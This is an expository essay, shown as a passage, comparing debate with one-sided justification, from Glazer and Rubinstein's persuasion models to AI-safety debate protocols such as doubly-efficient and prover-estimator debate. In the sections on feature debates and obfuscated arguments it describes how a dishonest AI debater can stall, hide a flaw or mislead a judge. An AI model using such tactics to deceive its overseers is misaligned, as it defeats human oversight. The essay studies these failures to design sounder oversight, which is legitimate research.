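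Suppose A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the case in which the earlier rule wrongly rejects A. A's supporter can now concede Thursday. To win, B's supporter must then show that B is better on Monday, Wednesday or Friday. B is better on none of them, so B's supporter loses. A speaker can therefore sometimes prove his case by conceding a day, because the judge can infer from the concession which three days he is claiming.

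Lipman's own example of a claim followed by a reply is more extreme. An observer, such as a judge setting damages, has to choose the correct amount from 1,000 possibilities. The claimant wants a high amount and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low one and can disprove any particular false amount, but he can't directly prove the true one. There is time for two messages.

The judge can learn the exact amount if the claimant first names a figure and the defendant then replies. The judge accepts the figure unless the defendant refutes it, in which case he awards the lowest amount. The claimant does best to name the true figure, which the defendant can't refute. If both messages come from the defendant, who has all the evidence, they can rule out only two amounts, and in any equilibrium there is some pair of messages after which at least 998 remain possible. Lipman notes that the judge would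 prefer the exchange between claimant and defendant to 500 messages from the defendant alone.

This result assumes that the defendant can refute every false claim. A claim that the claimant can make freely is then valuable because it determines what the defendant has to disprove. Otherwise, the claimant could choose a false figure that the defendant cannot refute.

### The debate consistency principle

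If Monday's report is a stronger argument than Wednesday's, it seems natural to expect it to be stronger whichever comes first. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the debate consistency principle. In the version in their expository note, exactly one of any two arguments is a winning reply to the other.

The best rule in the first table breaks this principle in two ways. If A's supporter opens with Monday and B's supporter replies with Wednesday, A wins. A also wins if they swap days, so neither day is a winning reply to the other. Thursday and Friday are each a winning reply to the other, so B wins whichever of the two A's supporter opens with.

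The judge has good reason to choose A in both exchanges involving Monday and Wednesday. When B's supporter answers Monday with Wednesday, the judge infers from the missing Tuesday reply that A is better on Tuesday. When he answers Wednesday with Monday, the judge infers from the missing Thursday reply that A is better on Thursday. Lipman adds that this asymmetry is intuitive if we think of the opening as a claim and the reply as a refutation, since the same day means something different in each role.

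Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule breaks the principle, and counting winning replies shows why. Five days form ten pairs, and consistency requires exactly one winning reply for each pair, or ten in total. A two-day combination uses one winning reply and a three-day combination uses two. A best rule has either two combinations of two days and three of three days, which use 2 + 6 = 8 winning replies, or three combinations of two days and two of three days, which use 3 + 4 = 7. At least two pairs therefore have no winning reply in either direction.

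A judge who gives the same fact different weight depending on which argument it answers is therefore not necessarily reasoning badly. In this model, he would make more mistakes if he ranked the arguments consistently. The result doesn't show whether real judges who do this are drawing the right inferences.

### Which replies people find strongest

Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies they would choose in several imaginary debates. In one, the student wants to show that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and the opponent has just presented evidence that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student has evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present only one.

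Of the 38 students who answered this question, 50% chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Another 62 students were given Amsterdam as the opponent's example, and 78% of them chose Brussels. Rubinstein's *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps* reports a larger survey of about 600 students. Against Bangkok, 51% chose Manila and 23% chose Mexico City, and against Amsterdam, 71% chose Brussels.

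Glazer and Rubinstein think that replying with a distant city sounds like admitting that the nearer city supports the opponent. A student who answers Bangkok with Mexico City seems to concede that Manila also supports the opponent. But the students may also have believed that education follows similar trends in neighbouring countries, in which case Manila would be better evidence about Bangkok's region than Mexico City is.

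Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people about the television channels, giving them a choice between answering an opponent's Tuesday report with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's. In another question, two friends disagree about a band, and one of them praises the musician on the far left. About 66% thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician standing next to him than the one standing fourth from the left. The order of the two options made no difference. Glazer and Rubinstein don't give the number of respondents for this question.

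These answers suggest that many people don't treat equally informative replies as equally strong, but they are weak evidence for the theory of optimal rules. Under the best rule in the first table, Wednesday does beat Tuesday and Thursday doesn't. But Friday also beats Tuesday, although it is further from Tuesday than Thursday is, and Monday doesn't, although it is as close as Wednesday. The order of the days also has no special role in the model, so renaming them could give an equally good rule under which Thursday beats Tuesday and Wednesday doesn't. People may simply prefer a reply that stays close to the previous speaker's example.

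The respondents were also choosing what to say, and nobody measured whether hearing their preferred replies would make a judge's verdicts more accurate. We can't tell from the surveys how often listeners notice a missing reply, or whether they draw the correct conclusion from it.

A question about one-sided persuasion tests this kind of inference more directly. Another player draws one card from each of two packs numbered from 1 to 100 and wants to convince you that they add up to more than 100. He may show you only one card, and he shows a 59. He would have shown his higher card, so the other is at most 59. Only 18 of those 59 values are high enough, so the total is probably not above 100. If he had chosen which card to show at random, the total would probably be above 100, because 59 of the other card's 100 possible values would be high enough. Rubinstein and Glazer asked more than 1,500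 people, and 57% correctly guessed that the total was not above 100.

Survey responses gave less support to the best one-speaker rule. In the question, an exam has three questions on one page and two on the other, and a candidate who wants to show that he can answer at least three may choose only two to answer. According to the rule, two correct answers from the same page should be more convincing than one from each page. Of 1,300 respondents, 28% agreed, 19% thought the opposite, and more than half saw no difference. Rubinstein himself warns readers to be sceptical of such surveys, since a researcher can choose to report only the ones that support his thesis.

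## When does the advantage of debate shrink or reverse?

In the five-aspect model, the best sequential debate leads to mistakes in three of the 32 states and the best one-speaker rule in four. Small changes to the model can remove this gap, reverse it or widen it. The table shows these changes one at a time.

| Change to the model | Mistakes with one speaker | Mistakes with a debate |
|---|---|---|
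| None | 4 | 3 |
| Both debaters speak at the same time | 4 | 4.5 |
| The rule can mention only two groups of aspects | 4 | 7 |
| Speakers present their earliest favourable days | 6 | 7 |
| Speakers may concede a day | 4 | 0 |
| The judge hears three reports instead of two | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row describes what happens when the speakers follow a simple habit. The other rows give the fewest mistakes that any rule allows.

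### Speaking at the same time

If B's supporter has to choose his report before hearing the one from A's supporter, and the judge keeps the best sequential rule, the judge makes five mistakes instead of three.

When A is better only on Monday and Wednesday, B's supporter in a sequential debate hears A's argument first and can answer Monday with Tuesday or Wednesday with Thursday. In a simultaneous debate he has to guess, and he guesses wrong half the time, so the state counts as half a mistake. The same is true of four other states where A is better on two days, so the five states together add 2.5 mistakes. Guessing helps the judge only in the state where A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because A's supporter always loses the sequential debate there but wins the simultaneous one half the time.

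Glazer and Rubinstein describe another simultaneous rule with five mistakes, in which B's supporter wins if his day is next to A's in the week, with Friday next to Monday. They state that no simultaneous rule makes fewer than five. Their proof counts some mistakes one and a half times, however, and the true minimum is 4.5. This rule reaches it:

| A's supporter shows | B's supporter wins by showing |
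|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday or Thursday |
| Tuesday | Monday or Thursday |
| Wednesday | Monday or Tuesday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Wednesday |
| Friday | Monday |

The judge is always wrong in two states, one where A is better on exactly Monday and Friday and one where A is better on exactly Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. He is wrong half the time in five other states.

To see why he can't do better, consider the 20 states in which one channel leads by a single day. Each costs half a mistake unless one speaker has a report that wins whatever the other shows. The saving from a report depends on how many of the opponent's four possible reports it beats:

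- A report that beats two guarantees the right verdict in one of the 20 states, which saves half a mistake.
- A report that beats three guarantees the right verdict in three states and the wrong one in a fourth, which saves one mistake overall.
- A report that beats all four always wins, and this alone causes five mistakes.
- A report that beats one or none saves nothing.

The two speakers have ten possible reports between them. There are 20 ways to pair one of A's reports with one of B's for a different day, and each pairing has one winner, so the ten reports have 20 wins in total. If each report beats two others, together they reduce the number of mistakes from 10 to 5. The rule in the table replaces three of these reports with two that beat three and one that beats none. This prevents two mistakes instead of 1.5, so 4.5 mistakes remain overall. Further replacements don't help, because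 the reports would then prevent mistakes in the same states, and these count only once.

In this model, simultaneous debate is slightly worse than hearing one speaker. An opponent helps only if they can tailor their reply to what the other speaker has just said.

### Judges who favour one position

Experimenters often use simultaneous speeches anyway, because they worry that a judge will give the last speaker too much weight. The best sequential rule doesn't have this problem, since at least two of its three mistakes favour the speaker who opens. A judge who always sided with the last speaker would choose B whenever B's supporter had anything to present, and would make 15 mistakes instead of three.

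*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker. Four stronger models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with three turns each and 290 sequential debates per pair of models. The judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure how many wrong verdicts this bias would cause.

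Openers may also have lost some debates because they picked a side that the judge found unconvincing. Before choosing a side, the opener read a description of the judge that the experimenters had written to conflict with the opener's own opinion. Openers often switched sides to suit this description, but the actual judge had no instructions to match it. The judge seemed to have opinions of its own, since across 12 sequential debates on the same question, it gave its more common verdict 85.9% of the time on average.

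Older models showed a similar preference without this complication. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged competition debates between four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke later, usually the last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used simultaneous speeches to avoid the problem.

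People may instead favor the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate between two AI models about who committed the crime in a detective story. The models took turns, and the same side went first in each of the three stages. Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so about 60% sided with the first speaker in either case.

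There were only four stories, though, and the speaking order within each story never changed. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it went second may have been harder. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, also found that the first speaker had more influence, but their AI models voted on the answer without a judge.

Randomizing the speaking order gives both sides the same chance of speaking last. It doesn't make the judge more accurate, because he still reaches some verdicts for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

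### Rules that people can state

Nobody in real life uses a rule like "Wednesday or Friday beats Tuesday, but only Thursday beats Wednesday". Glazer and Rubinstein think this is because people need rules they can state in ordinary words, using distinctions they already make.

In their example about education in five capitals, the natural distinction is between the Far East (Bangkok and Manila) and everywhere else (Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels). The best debate rule that uses only these two groups requires the second speaker to answer a city with another from the same group. The first speaker then wins only if he has every city in one of the groups. This rule makes seven mistakes. He wrongly wins if he has just Bangkok and Manila, and wrongly loses in the six states where he has one Far Eastern city and two of the other three.

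With the same two groups, a judge who hears one speaker can ask for two cities from the same group. This is the best one-speaker rule from the five-day example, so he makes only four mistakes, and one-sided justification is now clearly better.

The example favours the single speaker because its groups of three and two are the ones his best rule needs. Glazer and Rubinstein also worked out the best debate rules for other vocabularies. The table compares these with the best one-speaker rules for the same vocabularies. One can find the one-speaker rules by trying each possibility.

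| What the rule can mention | Mistakes with one speaker | Mistakes with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Each aspect by name | 4 | 3 |
| A group of three and a group of two | 4 | 7 |
| A group of one and a group of four | 6 | 9 |
| Whether two aspects are neighbours in a line | 5 | 5 |
| Which of two aspects ranks higher | 10 | 10 |

Debate does better than one-sided justification only when the rule can refer to each aspect by name. Ranking the aspects helps neither protocol. If the second speaker must answer with a higher-ranked aspect, the first speaker wins exactly when the top-ranked aspect supports him, so the verdict is the same as if the judge had looked at that aspect alone.

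### What if the judge doesn't commit to a rule?

So far we have assumed that the judge announces a rule and keeps to it, but the best sequential rule doesn't need this commitment. If the speakers choose their reports as described earlier, the rule always gives the verdict that is correct in most of the remaining states, so the judge has no reason to abandon it. This situation is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only his own behaviour.

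The same debate has other equilibria, including one that Glazer and Rubinstein find particularly natural. A's supporter opens with the earliest day in his favour. B's supporter replies with the next day in his own favour, or with his earliest if no later day favours him. The judge assumes that any day before the opening one favours B and that any day skipped between the two favours A. He counts the days on each side and chooses the side with more, or A if there is a tie.

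For example, if A's supporter opens with Tuesday and B's supporter replies with Friday, the judge infers that B is better on Monday and A is better on Wednesday and Thursday. He now knows about all five days and correctly chooses A.

The judge learns much less if A's supporter opens with Monday and B's supporter replies with Tuesday, because neither has skipped a day. Either option could be better on each of the other three days, which leaves eight possible states, and A has a majority in four of them. The judge chooses A and is wrong in the other four. He makes three more mistakes, which occur when A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, only on Tuesday and Wednesday, or only on Tuesday, Thursday and Friday.

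The judge makes seven mistakes in this debate equilibrium. That alone doesn't show that a single speaker would do better, because he could also fall into a simple habit, such as always showing his two earliest favourable days. The judge's best response to that habit is to accept any two days from Monday to Thursday and reject any pair that includes Friday. The judge then makes six mistakes, one for each accepted pair when those are A's only favourable days, which is still one fewer than in the debate.

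We can't tell from theory alone which equilibrium people would reach. In the survey, most respondents answered Tuesday with Wednesday, which fits the simple habit at least as well as the best rule. Under the habit, B's supporter always answers Tuesday with Wednesday if they have it, and nobody has to remember a table.

### Longer arguments and concessions

The advantage of debate also depends on a tight limit on the number of reports. With three reports, the judge makes no mistakes when listening to a single speaker, so debate can at best do equally well. It does if A's supporter shows two days and B's supporter has to answer with a particular third day. For example, the required answer to Monday and Tuesday could be Wednesday, and the required answer to Monday and Wednesday could be Thursday. There are ten pairs of days and ten sets of three, and the judge can match each pair to a different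 set of three that contains it.

Allowing concessions, by contrast, increases the advantage of debate. As the previous section showed, a debate can be free of mistakes if A's supporter may open by admitting that B is better on some day. But allowing concessions does not make one-sided justification more accurate. If the judge accepts a speaker who shows that A is better on Monday and concedes Tuesday, he is wrong in the four states where A is better on Monday alone or on Monday and one of the last three days. Accepting a speaker who concedes both days leads to even more mistakes. Any rule that rewards a concession therefore leads to at least four mistakes, which is no better than the best rule without concessions.

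The gap between the protocols grows from one mistake to four, because the claim behind a concession helps only if an opponent is there to refute it.

### Feature debates

In all these results, the question is which side has the majority of five equal facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a model that allows many other questions. They describe the world as an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is the value of some function of these features, also between 0 and 1. For instance, the features might be the pixels of a picture, and the question might be how likely the picture is to show a dog.

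Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds, with the first debater chosen at random. They can't lie, because the judge could check a feature and punish the liar. After seeing 2*N* features, the judge forms an estimate by averaging over all the worlds that fit them. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins.

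A judge who takes the arguments at face value ignores the fact that the speakers chose what to show him. In the five-aspect model, he would learn nothing from a missing reply. After hearing one report for each channel, he could only toss a coin, and he would make 15 mistakes on average. He would make ten if he listened to one speaker and accepted any two favourable reports. Debate is therefore worse than one-sided justification for this judge, at least on this question.

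### When feature debates find the truth

Kovařík and Carey proved that the true answer wins a debate if the question depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. A single speaker defending a false answer could leave out the features that show it is false.

Debate can also work with fewer rounds if the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. It is convenient to measure belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence then adds a fixed amount or subtracts one, and both debaters do best to present their strongest evidence. The judge ends with

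prior log-odds + the *N* strongest pieces for the claim − the *N* strongest pieces against it.

The order of the speeches makes no difference. The remaining error is the difference between the evidence each side didn't have time to present.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Two pieces of evidence support it, with strengths 3 and 1, and three pieces count against it, with strength 2 each. Together they add up to 4 − 6 = −2, so the claim has a probability of about 12%.

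| What the judge hears | Final log-odds | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two arguments from the claim's supporter | 4 | 98% |
| One-round debate | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Two-round debate | 4 − 4 = 0 | 50% |
| Three-round debate | 4 − 6 = −2 | 12% |

The judge still reaches the wrong verdict after the one-round debate, because the supporter has one strong argument and the opponent has many weaker ones. But the debate misleads the judge much less than two arguments from the supporter alone. So for a judge who doesn't account for selective evidence, debate can be better or worse than one-sided justification, depending on the question.

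Kovařík and Carey found another favourable case, in which some features matter much more than others. They assume that each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and that an argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If *L* measures how strongly the answer depends on the features overall, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. The error is therefore at most *L*/32 after 25 rounds and *L*/1,024 after 100.

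### When they fail

If the question depends on even one more feature than a debater can reveal, the debate's result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey give three kinds of examples.

Some questions are much harder to argue for one side than for the other. Suppose a route is passable only if all 11 of its bridges are open, and each debater can reveal ten facts. If every bridge is open, the honest debater can't show all of them, and his opponent uses his own turns on irrelevant facts. In the extreme case, the judge thinks an open bridge so unlikely that his estimate of the chance that the route is passable stays at zero until he has seen all 11. The judge could avoid this mistake by asking why the opponent never showed a closed bridge, but the judge in this model doesn't make such inferences.

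In other debates, the outcome stays uncertain until the last fact is revealed. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, a judge who knows all but one of them still gives each answer a 50% chance. If he expects nearly every switch to be off, he is confident after each argument but changes his mind whenever someone reveals a switch that is on. He ends up agreeing with whoever revealed the last switch that was on.

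A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that would make the true answer false. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. The dishonest debater can repeat this until time runs out, or find one problem that takes several turns to resolve.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by running the debate with the speaking order reversed and being suspicious if the result changes a lot. In their model, a debater always does at least as well going second as going first. If the judge's estimate would be 0.2 with one order and 0.8 with the other, at least one of these is off by 0.3 or more. The order effects in the experiments above are a bad sign by this test, if they are real. But passing the test proves little, since the judge's estimate in the bridges example is zero whoever speaks first, and it is completely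 wrong.

### The missing challenges

The main objection to feature debates is that the speakers can't make claims about anything larger than a single feature or challenge each other's claims. The procedure that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed relies on such claims and challenges to settle a large question in a short debate.

Kovařík and Carey acknowledge the problem and give the example of a picture of which the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until one of them makes a claim about a single pixel, which the judge can check. Each claim also commits the debater who makes it, so a liar has to stay consistent with what he said before.

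Letting the debaters challenge each other would fix some of the failures above. The honest debater could ask his opponent to name a closed bridge, and the judge would need to check only that one. With 1,024 switches, each debater could say whether the number switched on in each half is odd or even. Since they disagree about whether the total is odd or even, they must disagree about at least one half, and they can divide that half again. After ten divisions, they disagree about a single switch.

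The failures of feature debate are therefore weak evidence against debates in which people or AI systems can speak freely. Some of these failures remain, since some questions may not divide neatly into parts and some true answers may need more explanation than any judge has patience for. Kovařík and Carey hoped to extend their model to larger claims, but this requires describing how each claim bears on the others.

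### What nobody has counted

Glazer and Rubinstein chose five aspects because it is the smallest interesting case. With only three, one speaker can prove a majority with two reports. They didn't intend a general theory, and sequential debate's advantage of three mistakes to four may not carry over to larger problems.

For one speaker, Chevaleyre and Maudet's formulas and simulations cover many more aspects. There is no matching count of the fewest mistakes in a sequential debate, either with one argument each or with several rounds. The five-aspect proof suggests that a single exchange would do poorly, because each opening gives the first speaker only one winning combination of facts. With 21 aspects he would have at most 21 winning combinations, but 352,716 different sets of 11 facts make a bare majority. More rounds would give the speakers more ways to signal what they are claiming, but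 would also let a single speaker present more evidence. Without the count, we don't know which protocol would gain more.

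## What does an opponent add when the judge can check only a few steps?

In the five-aspect model, speakers can show only facts that favour their own side. Suppose instead that they can claim anything and the judge can check a few of their claims. There are 101 facts, and A is the right choice if at least 51 of them favour it.

If only A's supporter speaks, he can list 51 facts, and the judge has to check all of them to be certain. If B's supporter may point to one item on the list, the judge needs to check only that one. As with Lipman's claim about three days, the list must contain a false item whenever A has no majority.

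Without an opponent, the judge could check some items at random, as the employer did with the applicant's references. This works badly for a list of 51, which may contain only one false item. It works better if the judge requires a longer list, because a speaker without a majority then has to include more false items.

| Items A's supporter must list | False items if A has no majority | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks if B's supporter knows a false item |
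|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | At least 1 | 49 | 1 |
| 68 | At least 18 | 10 | 1 |
| 101 | At least 51 | 5 | 1 |

However, requiring a longer list leads to false rejections. A judge who insists on 68 facts wrongly rejects A whenever between 51 and 67 facts favour it. If each fact is equally likely to favour A or B, this happens in more than 99.9% of the states in which A is correct.

### NP and PSPACE

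Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much an opponent can add. They assume a judge who works in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps he takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. This excludes methods whose steps double with each additional symbol, because they soon become impossible to carry out.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every correct "yes" has a written proof that such a judge can check. An example is whether a school can draw up a timetable that meets all its constraints. Finding a timetable may be very hard, but the judge can easily check one that a speaker presents. This kind of one-sided justification may not work when the answer is "no", since there may be no short proof that every timetable fails.

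PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such task is counting the primes among all numbers of up to 300 binary digits. A computer could check the numbers one by one, storing only the current number and the running total. But there are more of these numbers than atoms in the observable universe, so the judge could never read a list of the primes.

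In a debate, the proposer states the total for the range and for its lower and upper halves. If the total for the range is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong, and the critic says which. The proposer then divides that half, and they continue for about 300 rounds until a single number is left. The judge checks some additions and whether that number is prime.

The general proof treats a debate as a game. Any problem in PSPACE can take the form

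∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …),

where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. In words, the proposer has an opening *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, he has an answer *x*₂, and so on until the judge accepts. If the formula is true, the proposer can force a win, and otherwise the critic can. With only one statement, the formula is ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which is NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

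Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. But the theorem assumes that both speakers play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for what AI systems might do.

### Random questions to a lone speaker

The comparison so far is unfair to one-sided justification because it allows the lone speaker to submit only a written proof. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a lone speaker who answers the judge's random questions can also convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Researchers call such exchanges interactive proofs and write the result as IP = PSPACE.

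Suppose a speaker claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all four combinations of true and false, when it is true for only three. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* or *y*" has the same values as *x* + *y* − *xy*. Adding the values of this expression at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 gives *x* + 1. Adding the values of *x* + 1 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 gives the total, 1 + 2 = 3.

The judge asks the speaker for this expression in *x*. The true one would expose the lie, so the speaker has to make one up, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The judge then picks a number at random, say *x* = 5. The speaker's expression gives 11, but the judge gets 6 from the original formula (5 for *y* = 0 plus 1 for *y* = 1). Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie almost always fails. With 300 variables, the judge can deal with one variable at a time instead of checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

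This method requires a formula that still makes sense when *x* is 5. If a step is a person's judgement, such as whether a contract clause is fair, there is no such formula. We can ask the person about the contract with or without the clause, but no question corresponds to *x* = 5.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model human judgement as a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can write down. They point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations may consult a black box, but the theorem about debate remains true because the judge only has to consider ordinary cases.

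### When a lone speaker is enough

No method can let a lone speaker efficiently prove the result of every computation that relies on human judgements. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the result depends on many judgements all being right, the judge has to check every one. The list of 51 facts has the same problem.

They also show that a lone speaker is enough in some cases, such as when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share ε of the judgements change. The judge can then rely on spot checks. In their most efficient protocol he makes about 1/ε checks, provided that the speaker lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgement isn't very meaningful. They also object that debate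 needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes digital signatures as another way to do without an opponent. If an expert signs each of his answers, a speaker can give the judge a short cryptographic proof that he holds 51 signed answers in his favour. The judge then has little to check, and the computation needn't be robust. But the expert still has to answer every question the computation depends on, so signatures don't save him any time.

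### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time check can still take far longer than a person has. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function *f*, written DQC(*f*), as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided the honest speaker plays well. The speakers may write as much as they like.

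Suppose a circuit computes the answer, which means a network of simple gates such as AND and OR, each with two inputs. The speakers can then use cross-examination:

1. The proposer writes down the value of every gate.
2. The critic names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts the computation.
3. The judge reads which gate the critic named, and then reads the proposer's values for that gate and its two inputs.

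If the proposer's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates would have led to the correct answer. If the proposer has been honest, the critic has no wrong gate to name. Naming one gate out of *size* gates takes log₂(*size*) bits, and the judge reads three more, so

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(*size*) + 3.

A circuit with fewer than 1,024 gates can count the 101 facts and compare the total with 51, so the judge needs to read at most 13 bits. He needs at least seven, because a judge who reads six bits can reach at most 64 different places, even if he chooses each one based on what he has already read, and any of the 101 facts might decide the majority.

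Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems for which the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with fixed advice given to the judge for each length of question. Their proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. The proposer writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and the critic points to one wrong step.

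In their conclusion, they write that a question of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to the minimum than to the bound their theorem guarantees, which is 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates. The judge still reads very little under that bound, and doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit.

### Flaws that nobody can find

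An opponent helps only if he can find the mistake. In cross-examination he can do this by recomputing each gate in turn, but in the debate about primes he has to know the correct total for every range, which may take more computing power than anyone has.

Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human speakers and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution for it.

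Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example with a number that is the product of two large secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime. He divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both he and the critic know that some range does, but the critic can't tell which one. Whichever range the critic picks, the proposer divides it again.

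The judge can't simply believe a critic who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the test himself. The problem is more serious when the critic's confidence comes from something the judge can't check, such as experience with many similar questions.

The same thing can happen with the 101 facts. Suppose B's supporter knows that only 50 facts favour A, but not which of the 51 listed items is false. He has to guess, and will be right one time in 51. The judge would do just as well by picking an item at random, so the opponent adds nothing. If a proposer divides his argument into ten parts, divides one of those into ten, and then divides one of those into ten again, a critic who guesses each time finds a single hidden flaw in about one debate in a thousand.

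### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by requiring the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic can check the steps one by one, so it needs little more computing power than working through the argument takes, and it can win even if the proposer has unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement only a constant number of times, however long the argument is.

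This rules out the dishonest argument about the large number. To write it out in full, the proposer would have to show that each possible factor doesn't divide the number, and there are far too many factors.

The requirement also rules out many honest arguments. A speaker who defends a large computer program would have to explain every line in advance, including the parts nobody disputes. In the debate about primes, the proposer could leave almost everything out because the critic chose where to look.

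A constant number of judgements can still be large. People don't always give the same answer, so in one version the proposer states how likely a person is to say yes at each step, and the judge tests a disputed figure by collecting repeated answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the number of answers the judge needs as 192 *d*² log 100, where *d* is 150 times a constant *K* that limits how much small errors in the judgements can change the result. With *K* = 1, this is about 20 million answers for a single step. Proofs often use generous constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

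### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first proposed in 2025, lets the speakers leave parts of the argument unwritten. The critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The proposer divides his claim into parts.
2. The critic estimates how likely each part is to be true.
3. The proposer picks a part and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. He then divides that part in the same way.
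4. At the last level, a person judges the part that is left.

The proposer earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the critic's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. He loses if he gets the direction wrong. The protocol tests the critic's estimates against the critic's own estimates at the next level, and finally against the human judgement.

Suppose an argument has ten parts and one is false, but neither speaker knows which. The critic says that exactly one part is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will probably pick a true part, but the critic's estimate for that part is off by only ten percentage points. If the proposer hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The proposer therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither speaker can locate.

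A critic can also use the same tactic against a correct argument whose many parts must all be true. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. A small ρ means that the conclusion can hold despite a few mistakes.

For the majority of 101 facts, ρ is 51 if the proposer lists 51 facts, because one mistake among them is enough to change the verdict. If he lists 68, at least 18 must be wrong to change it, so ρ is 68/18, or about 3.8. An honest proposer can win only if he knows a stable argument for the true answer. If he doesn't, the protocol rejects his claim even when both speakers know that it is true. This tradeoff for avoiding false acceptances may be reasonable for a question about a large body of scientific studies, but much less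 so for a mathematical proof, where every step matters.

An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

The theorem has other limits. According to the theorem, an honest critic needs only moderately more computing power than the proposer, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good critic exists but not how to train one, because its construction requires the true answers. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The rewards encourage honest answers in training, but the verdict on a particular question can still be wrong.

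### Sampling the parts that matter

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues remove some of these limits with a simpler protocol. The proposer divides his claim into parts and says which ones are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, and the debate continues with that part until a person judges the last one.

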